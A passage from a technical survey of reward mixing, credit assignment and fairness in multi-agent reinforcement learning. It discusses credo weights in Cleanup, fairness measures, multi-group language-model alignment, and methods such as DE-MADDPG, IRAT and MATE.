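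Teams of language models raise the same issue. In *COSAC* (2026), several models answer multiple-choice questions and share a reward with two components. One is the fraction of models that answer correctly. The other is zero unless the most common answer is correct, and then it increases with the number of models that chose that answer. The paper's counterfactual method learned better than the alternatives tested, both with each component alone and with an equal mixture. Its lead was largest when the reward used only the consensus component, which suggests that credit methods help most when the reward gives the least information about individual contributions. But the test covered only ten questions.

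A designer with full control over such a team can also rerun it from an earlier point. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does this to estimate the value of a message, restarting the team from the point where a model sent it. *s³* instead gives every message, action and piece of private reasoning the whole team's credit. It compares independent teams on the same problem, which removes noise from differences in problem difficulty but does not separate useful members from unhelpful ones.

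### When agents cannot see who helped them

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a small task on which several of these methods fail. Two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both receive a larger collective reward if both doors are open, so the first agent must drop the key after using it. The task is difficult because an agent sees only the cells around it and cannot tell whether the other agent used the key before leaving it there. It is not a social dilemma, because an agent loses no reward by leaving the key.

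In the basic task, all nine methods tested, including COMA, QMIX and two forms of PPO, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem. When the agents could also see their own previous action, a plain policy-gradient method began to succeed, but the more elaborate methods still failed.

Some of these failures may have little to do with dividing credit between agents. In a version with one agent, one key and one door, a standard Q-learning method never got above 50% success despite an extensive search for good settings. QMIX and two other methods in the comparison also build on Q-learning, so they may have struggled with the individual part of the task before cooperation mattered.

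Malenfant and Richards also trained the successful policy-gradient agents with only one of the two rewards. The agents never opened both doors with the individual reward alone, and with the collective reward alone they did so much less often than with both rewards. The individual reward probably helps because it teaches an agent to find the key and open a door, and dropping the key is useful only once the other agent has learned to pick it up and use it.

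This supports combining individual and collective rewards, though the experiment did not vary their relative weights. The collective reward is an extra reward for joint success, not a share of what other agents earn, so the result does not apply directly to credo. The researchers made learning more reliable by adding a correction to the policy update that accounts for how the collective reward depends on the other agent's changing behaviour. The correction uses only the agent's own policy, but it needs the individual and collective rewards to be separate, which they are not in a single mixed reward.

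## Trade-offs between the groups' objectives

The weights in a mixed reward also affect who gains when the interests of an agent, its team and the population conflict. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off. Radke and colleagues present credo as a model of multi-objective optimisation, a field in which maximising a weighted sum of objectives normally leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome. That guarantee applies to a single learner, not to several agents that each maximise their own mixed reward.

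### One learner or several

If one learner controls every agent and maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with a positive weight on each group, its best policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy gives one group more without giving another less. A policy that did so would have a higher weighted sum. If a group has zero weight, the learner may choose a policy that could be improved for that group without making any other group worse off. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) therefore distinguishes Pareto-optimal policies from "weakly" Pareto-optimal ones, for which the only guarantee is that no alternative is better for every group at once.

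The weights in a credo shared by all agents matter only because the agents learn separately. A central learner that maximised the population's mean mixed reward would look for the same policy under ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ as under ⟨0, 0, 1⟩, because the mean mixed reward always equals the mean raw reward when each agent belongs to exactly one team.

An agent that learns separately can only choose its own policy. If all its weights are positive, its best policy is Pareto-optimal in the narrow sense that, while the other agents' policies stay fixed, the agent cannot raise one of its three reward components without lowering another. But all the agents might gain if they changed together. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 25 agents in five teams, b = 5, c = 1 and partners drawn equally from all teams, each agent with weights ⟨0.2, 0.6, 0.2⟩ does best to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders. If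 all of them do so, they earn 0.8 points per round on average. Cooperating with everyone would earn them 4, which is five times as much for every agent, every team and the whole population.

Identical rewards do not remove the problem, as the two drivers stuck on each other's roads showed, and different rewards can make it worse. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks in which some traffic is altruistic and minimises the total delay, while the rest minimises its own. In the worst case, this mixed traffic settles into more congestion than entirely selfish traffic would. The possible harm is largest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as that share approaches zero or one. It is also larger when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up.

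The result depends on the network, so a designer who gives teams different credos cannot assume that making one team more altruistic will help the population. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) covers a simpler case where altruists can only improve the worst-case guarantee. Each player chooses a single facility, and delays are linear. The worst equilibrium has at most 4/3 times the optimal delay when all players are selfish, 1.2 times when half are altruistic, and exactly the optimal delay when all are altruistic.

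### What a weighted sum can select

Even a single learner cannot reach every reasonable compromise by adjusting the weights on the teams' rewards. Suppose it can choose among three joint policies, which give two teams rewards of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With a weight of w on the first team and 1 − w on the second, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The first or last score is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4), although it is Pareto-optimal. A max-min rule, which maximises the reward of the worse-off team, does select it.

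If the compromise gave (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it, because (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line between the two extremes, while (4, 4) lies inside it. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) states the general rule that varying the weights finds every Pareto-optimal trade-off if the set of such trade-offs bulges outwards, and misses some if it does not.

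In the original example, every w below 0.5 leads to (0, 10) and every w above 0.5 leads to (10, 0). A designer who tried a hundred settings would find only two outcomes and might conclude that no compromise existed. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its experiments, where many different weights led to solutions the learner had already found.

If the learner tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme policies, each team gets 5 on average, which is better for both than 4. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in a standard single-learner problem with discounted rewards, the average returns that policies can achieve form a convex set, so each Pareto-optimal point is a best choice under some set of weights, though it may not be the only one. With w = 0.5, the even coin toss and (10, 0) both score 5, so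 the learner has no reason to prefer the toss. Separate agents also need a coin that all of them can see. If each tosses its own, they may play incompatible parts of the two policies.

The coin toss is also fair only on average, since each toss gives one team 10 and the other nothing. Applying the max-min rule to the average rewards gives the toss a score of 5, so it beats (4, 4). Applying the rule to each result and then averaging gives it zero. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging first, on the grounds that the other order cannot guarantee fair treatment across objectives. This seems right if the game is repeated often enough for luck to even out. If a team cannot tolerate a single bad episode, though, the second calculation describes its situation better.

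Averaging first also makes training harder. The same paper points out that the resulting measure depends on whole returns and that no reward calculated separately at each step can reproduce it. Credo's mixed reward is calculated at each step, so a designer cannot replace the system mean with the minimum and expect the agents to maximise the worst-off agent's return.

### Giving more weight to the worse-off

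Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for a fair measure of the common good:

- Impartiality: exchanging two people's rewards makes no difference.
- Efficiency: if some people gain and nobody loses, the measure rises.
- Equity: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, raises the measure.

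The population mean meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. An agent with the credo ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ therefore receives the same reward for a given total of apples, however they are distributed. Researchers have proposed several measures that depend on the distribution. The next table applies three of them, and the sum, to a new choice between three outcomes for two teams.

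| Rule | (12, 1) | (8, 3) | (4, 4) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 11 | 8 | (12, 1) |
| Nash welfare | 12 | 24 | 16 | (8, 3) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | (8, 3) |
| Max-min | 1 | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |

Max-min gives the strongest protection to the worst-off group but does not count the other groups' rewards. It ranks (4, 4) and (4, 10) equally, so it does not quite meet the efficiency condition. A stricter version, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest rewards, then the third-lowest, and so on.

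Nash welfare is the product of the groups' rewards. Maximising it protects every group from being left with almost nothing, since a reward near zero brings the product down. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) prefers it to max-min because it penalises inequality more gently. Nash welfare works properly only when the rewards are positive.

The generalised Gini function sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. By changing the weights, a designer can move gradually from the sum to max-min. In the table, (12, 1) scores highest if the weight on the worse-off team is below 2/3, (8, 3) between 2/3 and 0.8, and (4, 4) above 0.8. Fixed weights of 0.3 on the first team and 0.7 on the second would also select (8, 3), but only because the second team is poorer. If the outcomes were (1, 12), (3, 8) and (4, 4), the fixed weights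 would select (1, 12), while the generalised Gini function with the same weights would select (3, 8).

The α-fairness measures offer another adjustable scale. They add up x^(1−α)/(1 − α) for every agent's return x, or the logarithm of x when α = 1. As α rises from zero, the measure moves from the sum of returns through Nash welfare (at α = 1) towards max-min. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train agents on it. Each update divides the benefit to an agent by its expected return raised to the power α, after adding a constant to keep returns positive. If the constant is small, an agent that expects 300 points counts a third as much as one that expects 100 when α = 1, and a ninth as much when α = 2. The agents are thus trained on a weighted sum whose weights change with their expected returns.

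Xu and colleagues tested this in Cleanup and Commons Harvest. They report fairer outcomes and a higher total reward than with the same algorithms trained on the sum, even though those algorithms were trained to maximise the total. As with credo, an objective that differs from the total may have been easier to learn. They also prove that the agents approach a Nash equilibrium of the fair objective, where no agent can improve that objective alone, but several agents might still be able to improve it together.

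Zimmer and colleagues found that training agents directly on a fair measure was not enough. They gave each agent two networks. The self-oriented network learns to maximise the agent's own return and recommends actions to the team-oriented network, which learns to maximise the fair measure. Their experiments indicate that both networks are important. This is further evidence that individual reward can help agents learn even when the designer's goal is entirely collective.

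### Rewards on comparable scales

All these rules depend on how the designer measures each group's reward. Suppose the designer starts recording the second team's rewards in units a tenth of the size. The outcomes (12, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 4) become (12, 10), (8, 30) and (4, 40), although nothing has changed for either team. The sum now selects the third outcome instead of the first, max-min selects the first instead of the third, and the generalised Gini function selects the third instead of the second.

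Nash welfare still selects the second outcome because every product is ten times as large as before. But its choice depends on where zero is set. If the second team received a fixed bonus of 10 in the original units, the products would become 132, 104 and 56, and Nash welfare would select the first outcome. The sum therefore requires comparable units, max-min requires comparable levels, and Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero.

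Rewards are easy to compare in Cleanup because all agents earn them from the same apples. Comparison would be much harder in a traffic system where one team's reward measures minutes of delay and another's measures litres of fuel. With equal weights, it would then be hard to tell whose interests count more. The designer could normalise the rewards first, but the same weights would mean different things depending on whether the rewards were divided by their average, their highest possible value or their spread.

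The same difficulty affects any sum of efficiency and fairness. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) maximises (1 − β) times the total reward plus β times a fairness measure. Even with equal weights (β = 0.5), the total reward can affect the sum far more than fairness does. If the fairness measure is the sum of logarithms and each agent has 400 apples, giving one agent another apple raises the total by 1 but the fairness measure by only about 1/400.

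### Which rewards should be equal?

Because cleaners in Cleanup earn nothing directly, a high mean reward can hide large differences between agents. Radke and colleagues therefore measured equality with the formula

Equality = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Mᵢ − Mⱼ| / (2N²M̄),

where Mᵢ is agent i's mixed reward and M̄ is the population mean. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents receive the same amount. With six agents, it falls to 1/6 when one agent receives everything.

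In the reported results, the credos with the highest rewards also had high equality. Both ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ and the group of credos with high team weights were more equal than fully self-weighted agents. Full sharing necessarily scored a perfect 1 because all agents then receive the same mixed reward whatever they do.

The result depends on calculating equality from mixed rewards. In the trial with full sharing, where two agents picked about 700 apples each, equality is 1 on mixed rewards but 0.33 on raw rewards if the four cleaners picked none. The next table compares the two measures for two of the best credos, assuming a round 600 apples for each of the four pickers and none for the two cleaners.

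| Credo ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩ | Equality of mixed rewards | Equality of raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Full sharing is the most equal of the three credos by one measure and the least equal by the other. This reversal arises because full sharing left four agents without apples instead of two. It does not depend on exact apple counts, although the values come from one trial of each credo.

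The right measure depends on whether the agents actually transfer their rewards. If the rewards are money and the agents' owners have agreed to share it, a cleaner's owner is paid for the cleaning, and the mixed reward measures what each owner ends up with. If sharing is only a training signal, the cleaner never receives any apples, and the mixed reward used in training does not compensate anyone.

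Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, take the second view and count only individual rewards when measuring fairness. They note that earlier work on gifts between agents found improved fairness when it counted gifts together with individual rewards, but they argue that a gift is not part of the reward that the task defines. They also expect training on the collective return to worsen inequality, because it encourages some agents to clean all the time. The apple counts under full sharing fit that expectation.

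In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) studied several pursuers trying to catch an evader. The pursuers needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated coordination, but they learned unfair strategies in which one agent made most of the captures. Grupen then required the policies to be symmetrical, so that if two pursuers swapped places, they would also swap actions. With this restriction, the pursuers spread the captures evenly.

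In many applications, fairness should apply to users rather than agents. Zimmer and colleagues define it this way because one agent may serve many people. When agents control traffic lights, for example, the drivers benefit from short journeys, not the agents. Equality between the agents' rewards would then matter only as far as it reflected equality between drivers.

### Does equality cost efficiency?

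In Cleanup, moving from four cleaners to two raised both the number of apples and the equality of raw rewards, so there was no trade-off between them up to that point. Further gains in equality would be harder, because if the two remaining cleaners picked some apples, the river would get dirtier unless other agents took over the cleaning. In principle, the agents could take turns. If each cleaned in a third of the episodes and the work went as well as before, each of the six would average 400 apples. But every agent would have to learn both jobs and when to switch, and fixed roles are probably easier to learn.

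Max-min and Nash welfare barely distinguish the observed outcomes. If at least one agent cleans full time and picks nothing, both measures are zero, however many apples the others pick. A learner would receive no credit for increasing the number of pickers from two to four. Adding a constant to each return, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this for Nash welfare, but the size of the constant then affects how strongly the measure favours the cleaners.

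Some methods build equality into each agent's reward. Inequity aversion, for example, deducts one penalty when other agents earn more than the agent and another when they earn less. In the version that Kim and Sycara describe, each point by which another agent is ahead reduces the agent's reward by α/(N − 1), where α here is the strength of the penalty. An agent that is behind can therefore raise its own modified reward by making a better-off agent worse off, even if nobody gains an apple. This could happen in Cleanup, where agents have a beam for punishing others. The penalty can encourage cooperation, but it does not meet the efficiency condition.

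Kim and Sycara's method keeps each agent's rewards the same but changes how the agent learns from them. The agent estimates which change to its policy would most increase its own return and which would most increase the group's mean return. If the two changes conflict, it follows the one for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent whose return is below the mean therefore improves its own return only in ways that do not lower the mean. In modified versions of Cleanup, a coin-collecting game and an apple-harvesting game, they report that the method achieved higher collective reward than other methods and kept the outcomes fair.

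The paper proves that, with small enough steps, updating one agent's policy lowers neither that agent's own return nor the mean return. If all agents take small steps together, the mean still does not fall, but one agent's step may lower another agent's return. The proof therefore does not establish the paper's stronger claim that no agent's return falls. The second result, that all returns eventually become equal, also assumes that conflicts keep recurring for as long as the returns differ.

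### Loyalty to a team and harm to outsiders

Team weights introduce a more direct conflict, because they give an agent reason to help its teammates at outsiders' expense. The effective weights show how much harm an agent would have reason to accept. Suppose that an action brings a teammate one point and costs outsiders some amount in total, while the agent's own raw reward stays the same. The action raises the agent's mixed reward if the outsiders lose less than

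1 + φN/(ωm),

where N is the population size and m is the team size. For six Cleanup agents in pairs with ⟨0.2, 0.6, 0.2⟩, the limit is 10 points. With the same credo in the 25-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, it would be 16. Under ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, teammates and outsiders count equally, so the limit is one point. If the system weight is zero and the team weight is positive, there is no limit.

In Cleanup, a high team weight did little visible harm to agents on other teams, partly because an agent that cleans for its teammate also makes apples grow for everyone else. But the benefits were uneven. In the trial with ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, if each picker collected 600 apples, the team without a cleaner would collect 1,200 and each of the other two teams 600. After mixing, each member of the team without a cleaner would receive 600 points, while on the other teams a picker would receive 360 and a cleaner 240.

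A small system weight would make members of the team without a cleaner slightly more willing to clean. Agents outside a team might do much worse in an environment such as Commons Harvest, where taking apples for one team can prevent them from growing back for everyone. High rewards in Cleanup are therefore weak evidence of how agents with a large team weight would behave when a team's gain comes directly from other teams.

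### One language model for several groups

A similar choice arises when developers train a language model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developers use these comparisons to estimate a reward for each answer, and training favours answers with higher estimated rewards. Different groups may want different balances between, for example, helpfulness and harmlessness. A single learner serves all the groups, so they cannot get stuck in a bad equilibrium, but the developers still have to decide how to combine the groups' preferences.

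*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) lets each group set its own weights for the objectives. Each group also has a parameter p that determines how much it dislikes imbalance between rewards. When p = 1, the group's score is a weighted sum of the rewards, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest individual reward. With equal weights and p = 0.5, rewards of 4 and 0 score 1, while rewards of 2 and 2 score 2. Each group also sets a minimum acceptable score, and its target set contains every combination of rewards that reaches that score.

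Xiong and Singh offer two ways to serve several groups. Under "consensus", the model gets as close as it can to combinations that satisfy every group at once. Under "malfare minimisation", it minimises a weighted combination of the squared distances to each group's target set. A further parameter sets how strongly this method emphasises the group whose target is furthest away.

Their algorithm pursues these non-linear goals by optimizing a series of weighted sums. In each round, it finds the point in the target set closest to the model's current average rewards and uses the direction to that point as the new weights. It then trains the model with those weights and repeats. If the model is already harmless enough but not helpful enough, helpfulness gets more weight in the next round. The theoretical version returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, so, as with the coin toss,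 its answers may be balanced on average even if individual answers are not.

In the practical version, the developers first train one model per objective, and the rounds need no further training. To combine the models, they raise the probability each one gives to an answer to the power of its objective's weight, then multiply the results. Xiong and Singh used versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and ran seven rounds, estimating the average rewards from 100 samples.

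The new method was compared with max-min training, which maximises the lowest reward. The results were mixed for a single group whose objective depended only on the lower of two rewards. For harmlessness and humour, max-min training reached a minimum reward of 1.146, against 1.097 for the new method. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method did better, with 0.034 against −0.135.

The tests with two groups used the consensus goal. One group had p = 0.5 and five settings of its weights, while the other cared only about the lower reward. The next table shows the distance from the combinations that would satisfy both groups, so smaller is better. The comparison method is a variant of max-min training that also includes the first group's overall score.

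| First group's weights | Harmless and humorous: new method | Harmless and humorous: max-min variant | Harmless and helpful: new method | Harmless and helpful: max-min variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.408 | 0.992 | 0.230 | 1.073 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.577 | 1.171 | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.619 | 1.342 | 0.067 | 0.204 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

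The new method came closer than the max-min variant in seven of the ten cases, and its results varied less. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it directly optimises the distance reported in the table and the max-min variant does not.

The groups also disagreed little in the harmless and helpful test, where the second group required only that neither reward be negative. When Xiong and Singh trained for the first group alone, the distances were 0.229, 0.051, 0.015, 0.067 and 0.184. Adding the second group changed them by at most 0.001. The second group made more difference in the test with humour, where it required both rewards to be at least 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance rose from 0.217 for the first group alone to 0.406 for both groups.

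## Training with one combined reward or with separate components

After choosing the weights, a designer still has to decide where in training to apply them. Radke and colleagues add the weighted components together before the agents learn from them, so each agent receives a single number per step. Other methods combine the components later, for example in the critics or through a controller that chooses between several policies.

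### The basic training loop

With fixed weights, each step of training works as follows:

1. The agents act, and the environment gives each one its raw reward.
2. A shared process collects the raw rewards and computes the team and population means.
3. Each agent forms its mixed reward from its own reward and the two means.
4. Each agent stores this mixed reward with its observation and action, and later uses the record to update its policy.

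Deep Q-learning agents learn from a memory of past experience, while PPO agents learn from a recent batch and then discard it. This difference doesn't matter if the reward weights stay the same throughout a run, as they did for Radke and colleagues. But if a designer changes the weights during training, a Q-learning agent's memory will contain rewards mixed under the old weights. It is therefore safer to store the reward components separately and mix them only when the agent learns from them.

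The loop requires little communication. In Cleanup, each of the six agents reports one number per step and receives two. These numbers can arrive at any time before the next policy update, so an agent could send all 1,000 rewards from an episode in one message, as long as each reward stays matched to its step. After training, the agents no longer need the rewards. Sharing a mean does reveal some information, though. In a team of two, an agent can calculate its teammate's reward by doubling the mean and subtracting its own reward.

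Mistakes in this loop are easy to miss because the agents will usually still learn something. Logging each agent's raw reward, the team and system means, and the mixed reward at every step helps catch them. If all agents share a credo and each belongs to one team, the mean mixed reward should equal the mean raw reward at every step. If a programmer accidentally uses team sums instead of means, with teams of two and the credo ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, the mean mixed reward will be 1.8 times the mean raw reward.

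This check won't detect agents assigned to the wrong teams, because the total stays the same. A simple test for that mistake is to give one agent a reward of 1 and all the others 0. With the same credo, that agent should receive 0.6, its teammate 0.4 and the other agents 0.

Rewards alone may not explain why a population does badly, so it helps to log what the agents do. In Cleanup, counts of apples and cleaning actions showed that too many agents were cleaning under full sharing.

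### Problems with adding rewards before learning

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) and *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) both criticise this approach. The problem they study differs slightly from the one in credo, which derives every component from the same raw rewards. In their tasks, the team reward is a separate signal, such as a reward for scoring a goal in football, and the individual rewards are often hints that a designer added to guide learning.

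Individual and team rewards may be on very different scales. In Wang and colleagues' football task, a goal earns the team 1 point and a successful pass earns a player 0.4. If a player simply adds the two rewards, three successful passes earn it more than a goal.

Hints also come far more often than goals, so an agent gets very little evidence about how to earn the goal reward and may become good at following the hints without learning to win. In credo, the team reward can be more frequent than the individual one. A Cleanup agent that only cleans earns no individual reward, but its team's mean reward rises whenever its teammate picks an apple.

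Sheikh and Bölöni argue that a policy trained on the sum of the team and individual rewards can oscillate between the two. Critic errors may explain this, because a critic trained to predict a mixture of rare and frequent rewards may be more accurate on one at some times and on the other at other times. Without such errors, there should in principle be nothing to oscillate between, since a fixed weighted sum is a single objective. Sheikh and Bölöni show learning curves from single runs in one environment, and they report the same instability across random seeds and in all but the simplest of their four environments.

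Finally, a penalty for one agent can disrupt what the others learn. If a footballer runs off the pitch and the whole team shares the penalty, the teammates may learn to avoid whatever they were doing at the time. The same credit problem makes full sharing hard to learn from, and it affects credo whenever the team or system weight is positive. It doesn't arise if each agent adds only its own hints to the team reward.

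### Values add up, but best policies do not

The methods that keep components separate rely on the same linearity as Wang and Lawry's proof about returns. An agent's value is its expected discounted return when all agents follow a given joint policy. If the agent's mixed reward at step t is ψRₜ + φTₜ + ωSₜ, where R, T and S are its individual, team and system rewards, its value is

E[Σ γᵗ(ψRₜ + φTₜ + ωSₜ)] = ψE[Σ γᵗRₜ] + φE[Σ γᵗTₜ] + ωE[Σ γᵗSₜ].

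The three terms on the right are the values of the separate components, each multiplied by its weight. The equation requires the same discount factor and joint policy for every component.

A designer who has logged the components for one joint policy can therefore calculate the reward that policy would earn under any credo, without further training. But this doesn't show which policy would be best under that credo. Suppose an agent in a team of two can either pick apples, which earns it 10 and its teammate nothing, or clean, which earns it nothing and its teammate 16. The team's mean reward is 5 if the agent picks apples and 8 if it cleans.

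| Weights | Value of picking | Value of cleaning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 6.0 | 6.4 | clean |
| ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩ | 7.0 | 4.8 | pick |

The component values are the same in both rows, but the best action changes when the self weight passes 3/13, or about 0.23. The designer also cannot find the best mixed value by taking the best value of each component and adding them with their weights. With a self weight of 0.2, that would give 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, which neither action achieves because the two best values come from different actions.

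In a real environment, an agent would have to learn from experience how to behave well under the new weights. The other agents would be adapting too, which would change even the component values.

### Separate critics: DE-MADDPG

One way to use this property is to learn the value of each component with a separate critic, as Sheikh and Bölöni do in DE-MADDPG. Their method builds on MADDPG, in which each agent has a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions and predicts that agent's future reward.

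DE-MADDPG replaces these critics with a global critic that all agents share and a smaller local critic for each agent. The global critic predicts the team reward from all agents' observations and actions. Each local critic predicts its agent's individual reward from only that agent's observation and action.

To train a critic, the algorithm takes a stored experience and adds its reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the next step, which assumes that the agents follow their current policies. It then moves the critic's original estimate towards this total. The algorithm changes each agent's policy in the direction that most increases the sum of the global and local estimates.

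Sheikh and Bölöni present this as a way to avoid choosing a weight α for the team reward and 1 − α for the individual one. But if both critics are accurate, their estimates add up to the value of the summed rewards, so the method has the same goal as an agent with α = 0.5, in whatever units the designer measures the rewards. Any advantage over training on that sum should come from more accurate estimates, not from a better balance between the rewards.

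In the experiments, four bodyguards escort a VIP past ten bystanders. The team reward falls from 0 towards −1 as the threat from the bystanders grows, and a guard receives an individual reward of −1 when it is too close to the VIP or too far away. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 test episodes with eight random seeds, and values closer to zero are better. The full version adds a memory that prioritises some experiences over others and a second global critic to limit overestimates.

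| Scenario | Team reward: MADDPG | Team reward: separate critics | Team reward: full version | Individual reward: MADDPG | Individual reward: separate critics | Individual reward: full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 | −1.44 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 | −1.46 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 | −1.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
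| Pie in the face | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.11 |

Sheikh and Bölöni report improvements in team reward of 55%, 73% and 61% in the first three scenarios. These figures compare the full version with MADDPG and divide the gain by the full version's smaller loss. As a share of MADDPG's loss, the full version's gain is 36% to 42%, and separate critics alone account for a gain of 17% to 22%. The comparison may also reflect a difference in goals if the α in the MADDPG baseline was not 0.5.

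The individual reward improved much more, with separate critics removing 79% to 85% of the loss in the same three scenarios. A guard's distance from the VIP depends mainly on its own movements, so this reward is probably easier to predict without every other guard's observations and actions. But in the easiest scenario, separate critics alone made the individual reward worse.

Separate critics also saved computing power. MADDPG needs n critics that each take inputs from n agents, so the number of critic parameters grows with n². DE-MADDPG shares one global critic, so the number grows only in proportion to n, and it can train 25 agents with about as many parameters as MADDPG needs for 10. DE-MADDPG also took less time to train. But unlike credo, it needs every agent's observations and actions during training, because the global critic takes them as inputs.

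### Separate policies: IRAT

Separate critics are of limited help when the two rewards favour different behaviour, because a single policy still has to compromise between them. IRAT, a method by Wang and colleagues, therefore gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the frequent individual rewards and chooses the agent's actions during training. The team policy learns from the rare team reward, using the experience the individual policy collects. After training, the agent uses only its team policy.

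In each round, the algorithm runs the individual policies for some episodes. It then updates each policy on its own reward, taking a larger step if the update brings the policy closer to the team policy and a smaller step if it takes the policy further away.

The team policy learns from the same episodes, but the individual policy chose the actions. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the team policy to its probability under the individual policy. To keep learning stable, it also limits the update when this ratio is far from 1, so the team policy can learn very little if the two policies are very different.

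To prevent this, IRAT penalises each policy for differing from the other and changes the strength of each penalty during training. In one task, the penalty on the team policy falls from 1 to zero over 2 million steps, while the penalty on the individual policy rises from zero to 1. At first, the team policy mostly imitates the individual one, and later the individual policy moves towards behaviour that earns team reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the rising penalty, the individual policies drifted back towards behaviour that earns individual reward, and the team policies learned less.

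They compared IRAT with six alternatives. Four trained a single policy on the individual reward, the team reward, their sum, or the individual reward followed by the team reward. The fifth used two critics with one policy, much like DE-MADDPG. The sixth, PCGrad, also used one policy but removed the conflicting parts of the updates for the two rewards. Three small tasks varied how helpful the individual rewards were:

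- In the predator task, the individual rewards help but don't teach cooperation. Each of five predators earns 5 for touching prey, while the team earns 20 only if at least two predators touch the same prey.
- In the landmark task, they can mislead. Four agents must find two landmarks, with at least two agents at a landmark to discover it. Each agent's penalty depends on its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark, so finding the first one suddenly makes the penalty larger.
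- In the attack task, they conflict with the team reward. Three agents must reach a landmark at the same moment, but the landmark is smaller than they are and they lose individual reward if they collide.

IRAT earned the most team reward in all three tasks. In the landmark task, the other methods found at most one of the two landmarks. In the predator task, using two critics with one policy worked better than adding the rewards but worse than training on the individual reward alone. This suggests that separate critics solve only part of the problem.

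Wang and colleagues also replaced the predators' penalty for being far from prey with a reward for being close. IRAT did well in both versions, while the other methods that used individual rewards did better with the new one. Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to removing the penalties, which had cancelled out the positive team rewards. But training on the individual reward alone, which involves no team reward, also improved. The new reward rises much more steeply near the prey, which may also have helped.

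In the football task, IRAT controlled four players against a computer-controlled team and averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps. The other methods needed at least 20 million. But by the end of training, at 50 million steps, agents trained only on the team reward scored just as many. The individual rewards therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

Agents trained only on individual rewards began to score less after about 15 million steps, as they found other ways to earn those rewards. Agents trained on the sum learned quickly at first but eventually scored less than those trained only on the team reward. Players rarely passed under any of the methods, even though each successful pass earned a reward of 0.4. They mostly dribbled forward and shot, which was enough to beat this opponent.

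IRAT needs two policies and two critics per agent. The designer doesn't have to choose weights for the rewards, but does have to set the penalties and how they change. The final penalty on the individual policy was 1 in the predator task and 0.005 in football, so these settings may need as much tuning as the weights they replace.

The methods also differ in purpose, since IRAT's final policy optimizes only the team reward, while a credo agent continues to optimize its own reward as well. A method like IRAT could help establish whether Cleanup agents need a small self weight permanently or only while they are learning.

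### A controller above several policies: MATE

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) presents MATE, a method that trains a separate policy for each reward. The rewards are the true team reward and any number of auxiliary rewards that may help agents explore. Each agent has one policy for the true reward, one for each auxiliary reward, and a controller. At each step, the controller uses the agent's observation to choose which policy acts. All the policies learn from the resulting experience, each using its own reward, while the controller learns only from the true reward.

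A misleading auxiliary reward may waste some experience, but it doesn't change the controller's goal, and the controller can always choose the policy trained on the true reward. Yang and colleagues state that MATE converges to the best policy with tabular Q-learning. PPO normally learns only from the actions of the policy it is updating, so Yang and colleagues add a correction for actions that other policies chose.

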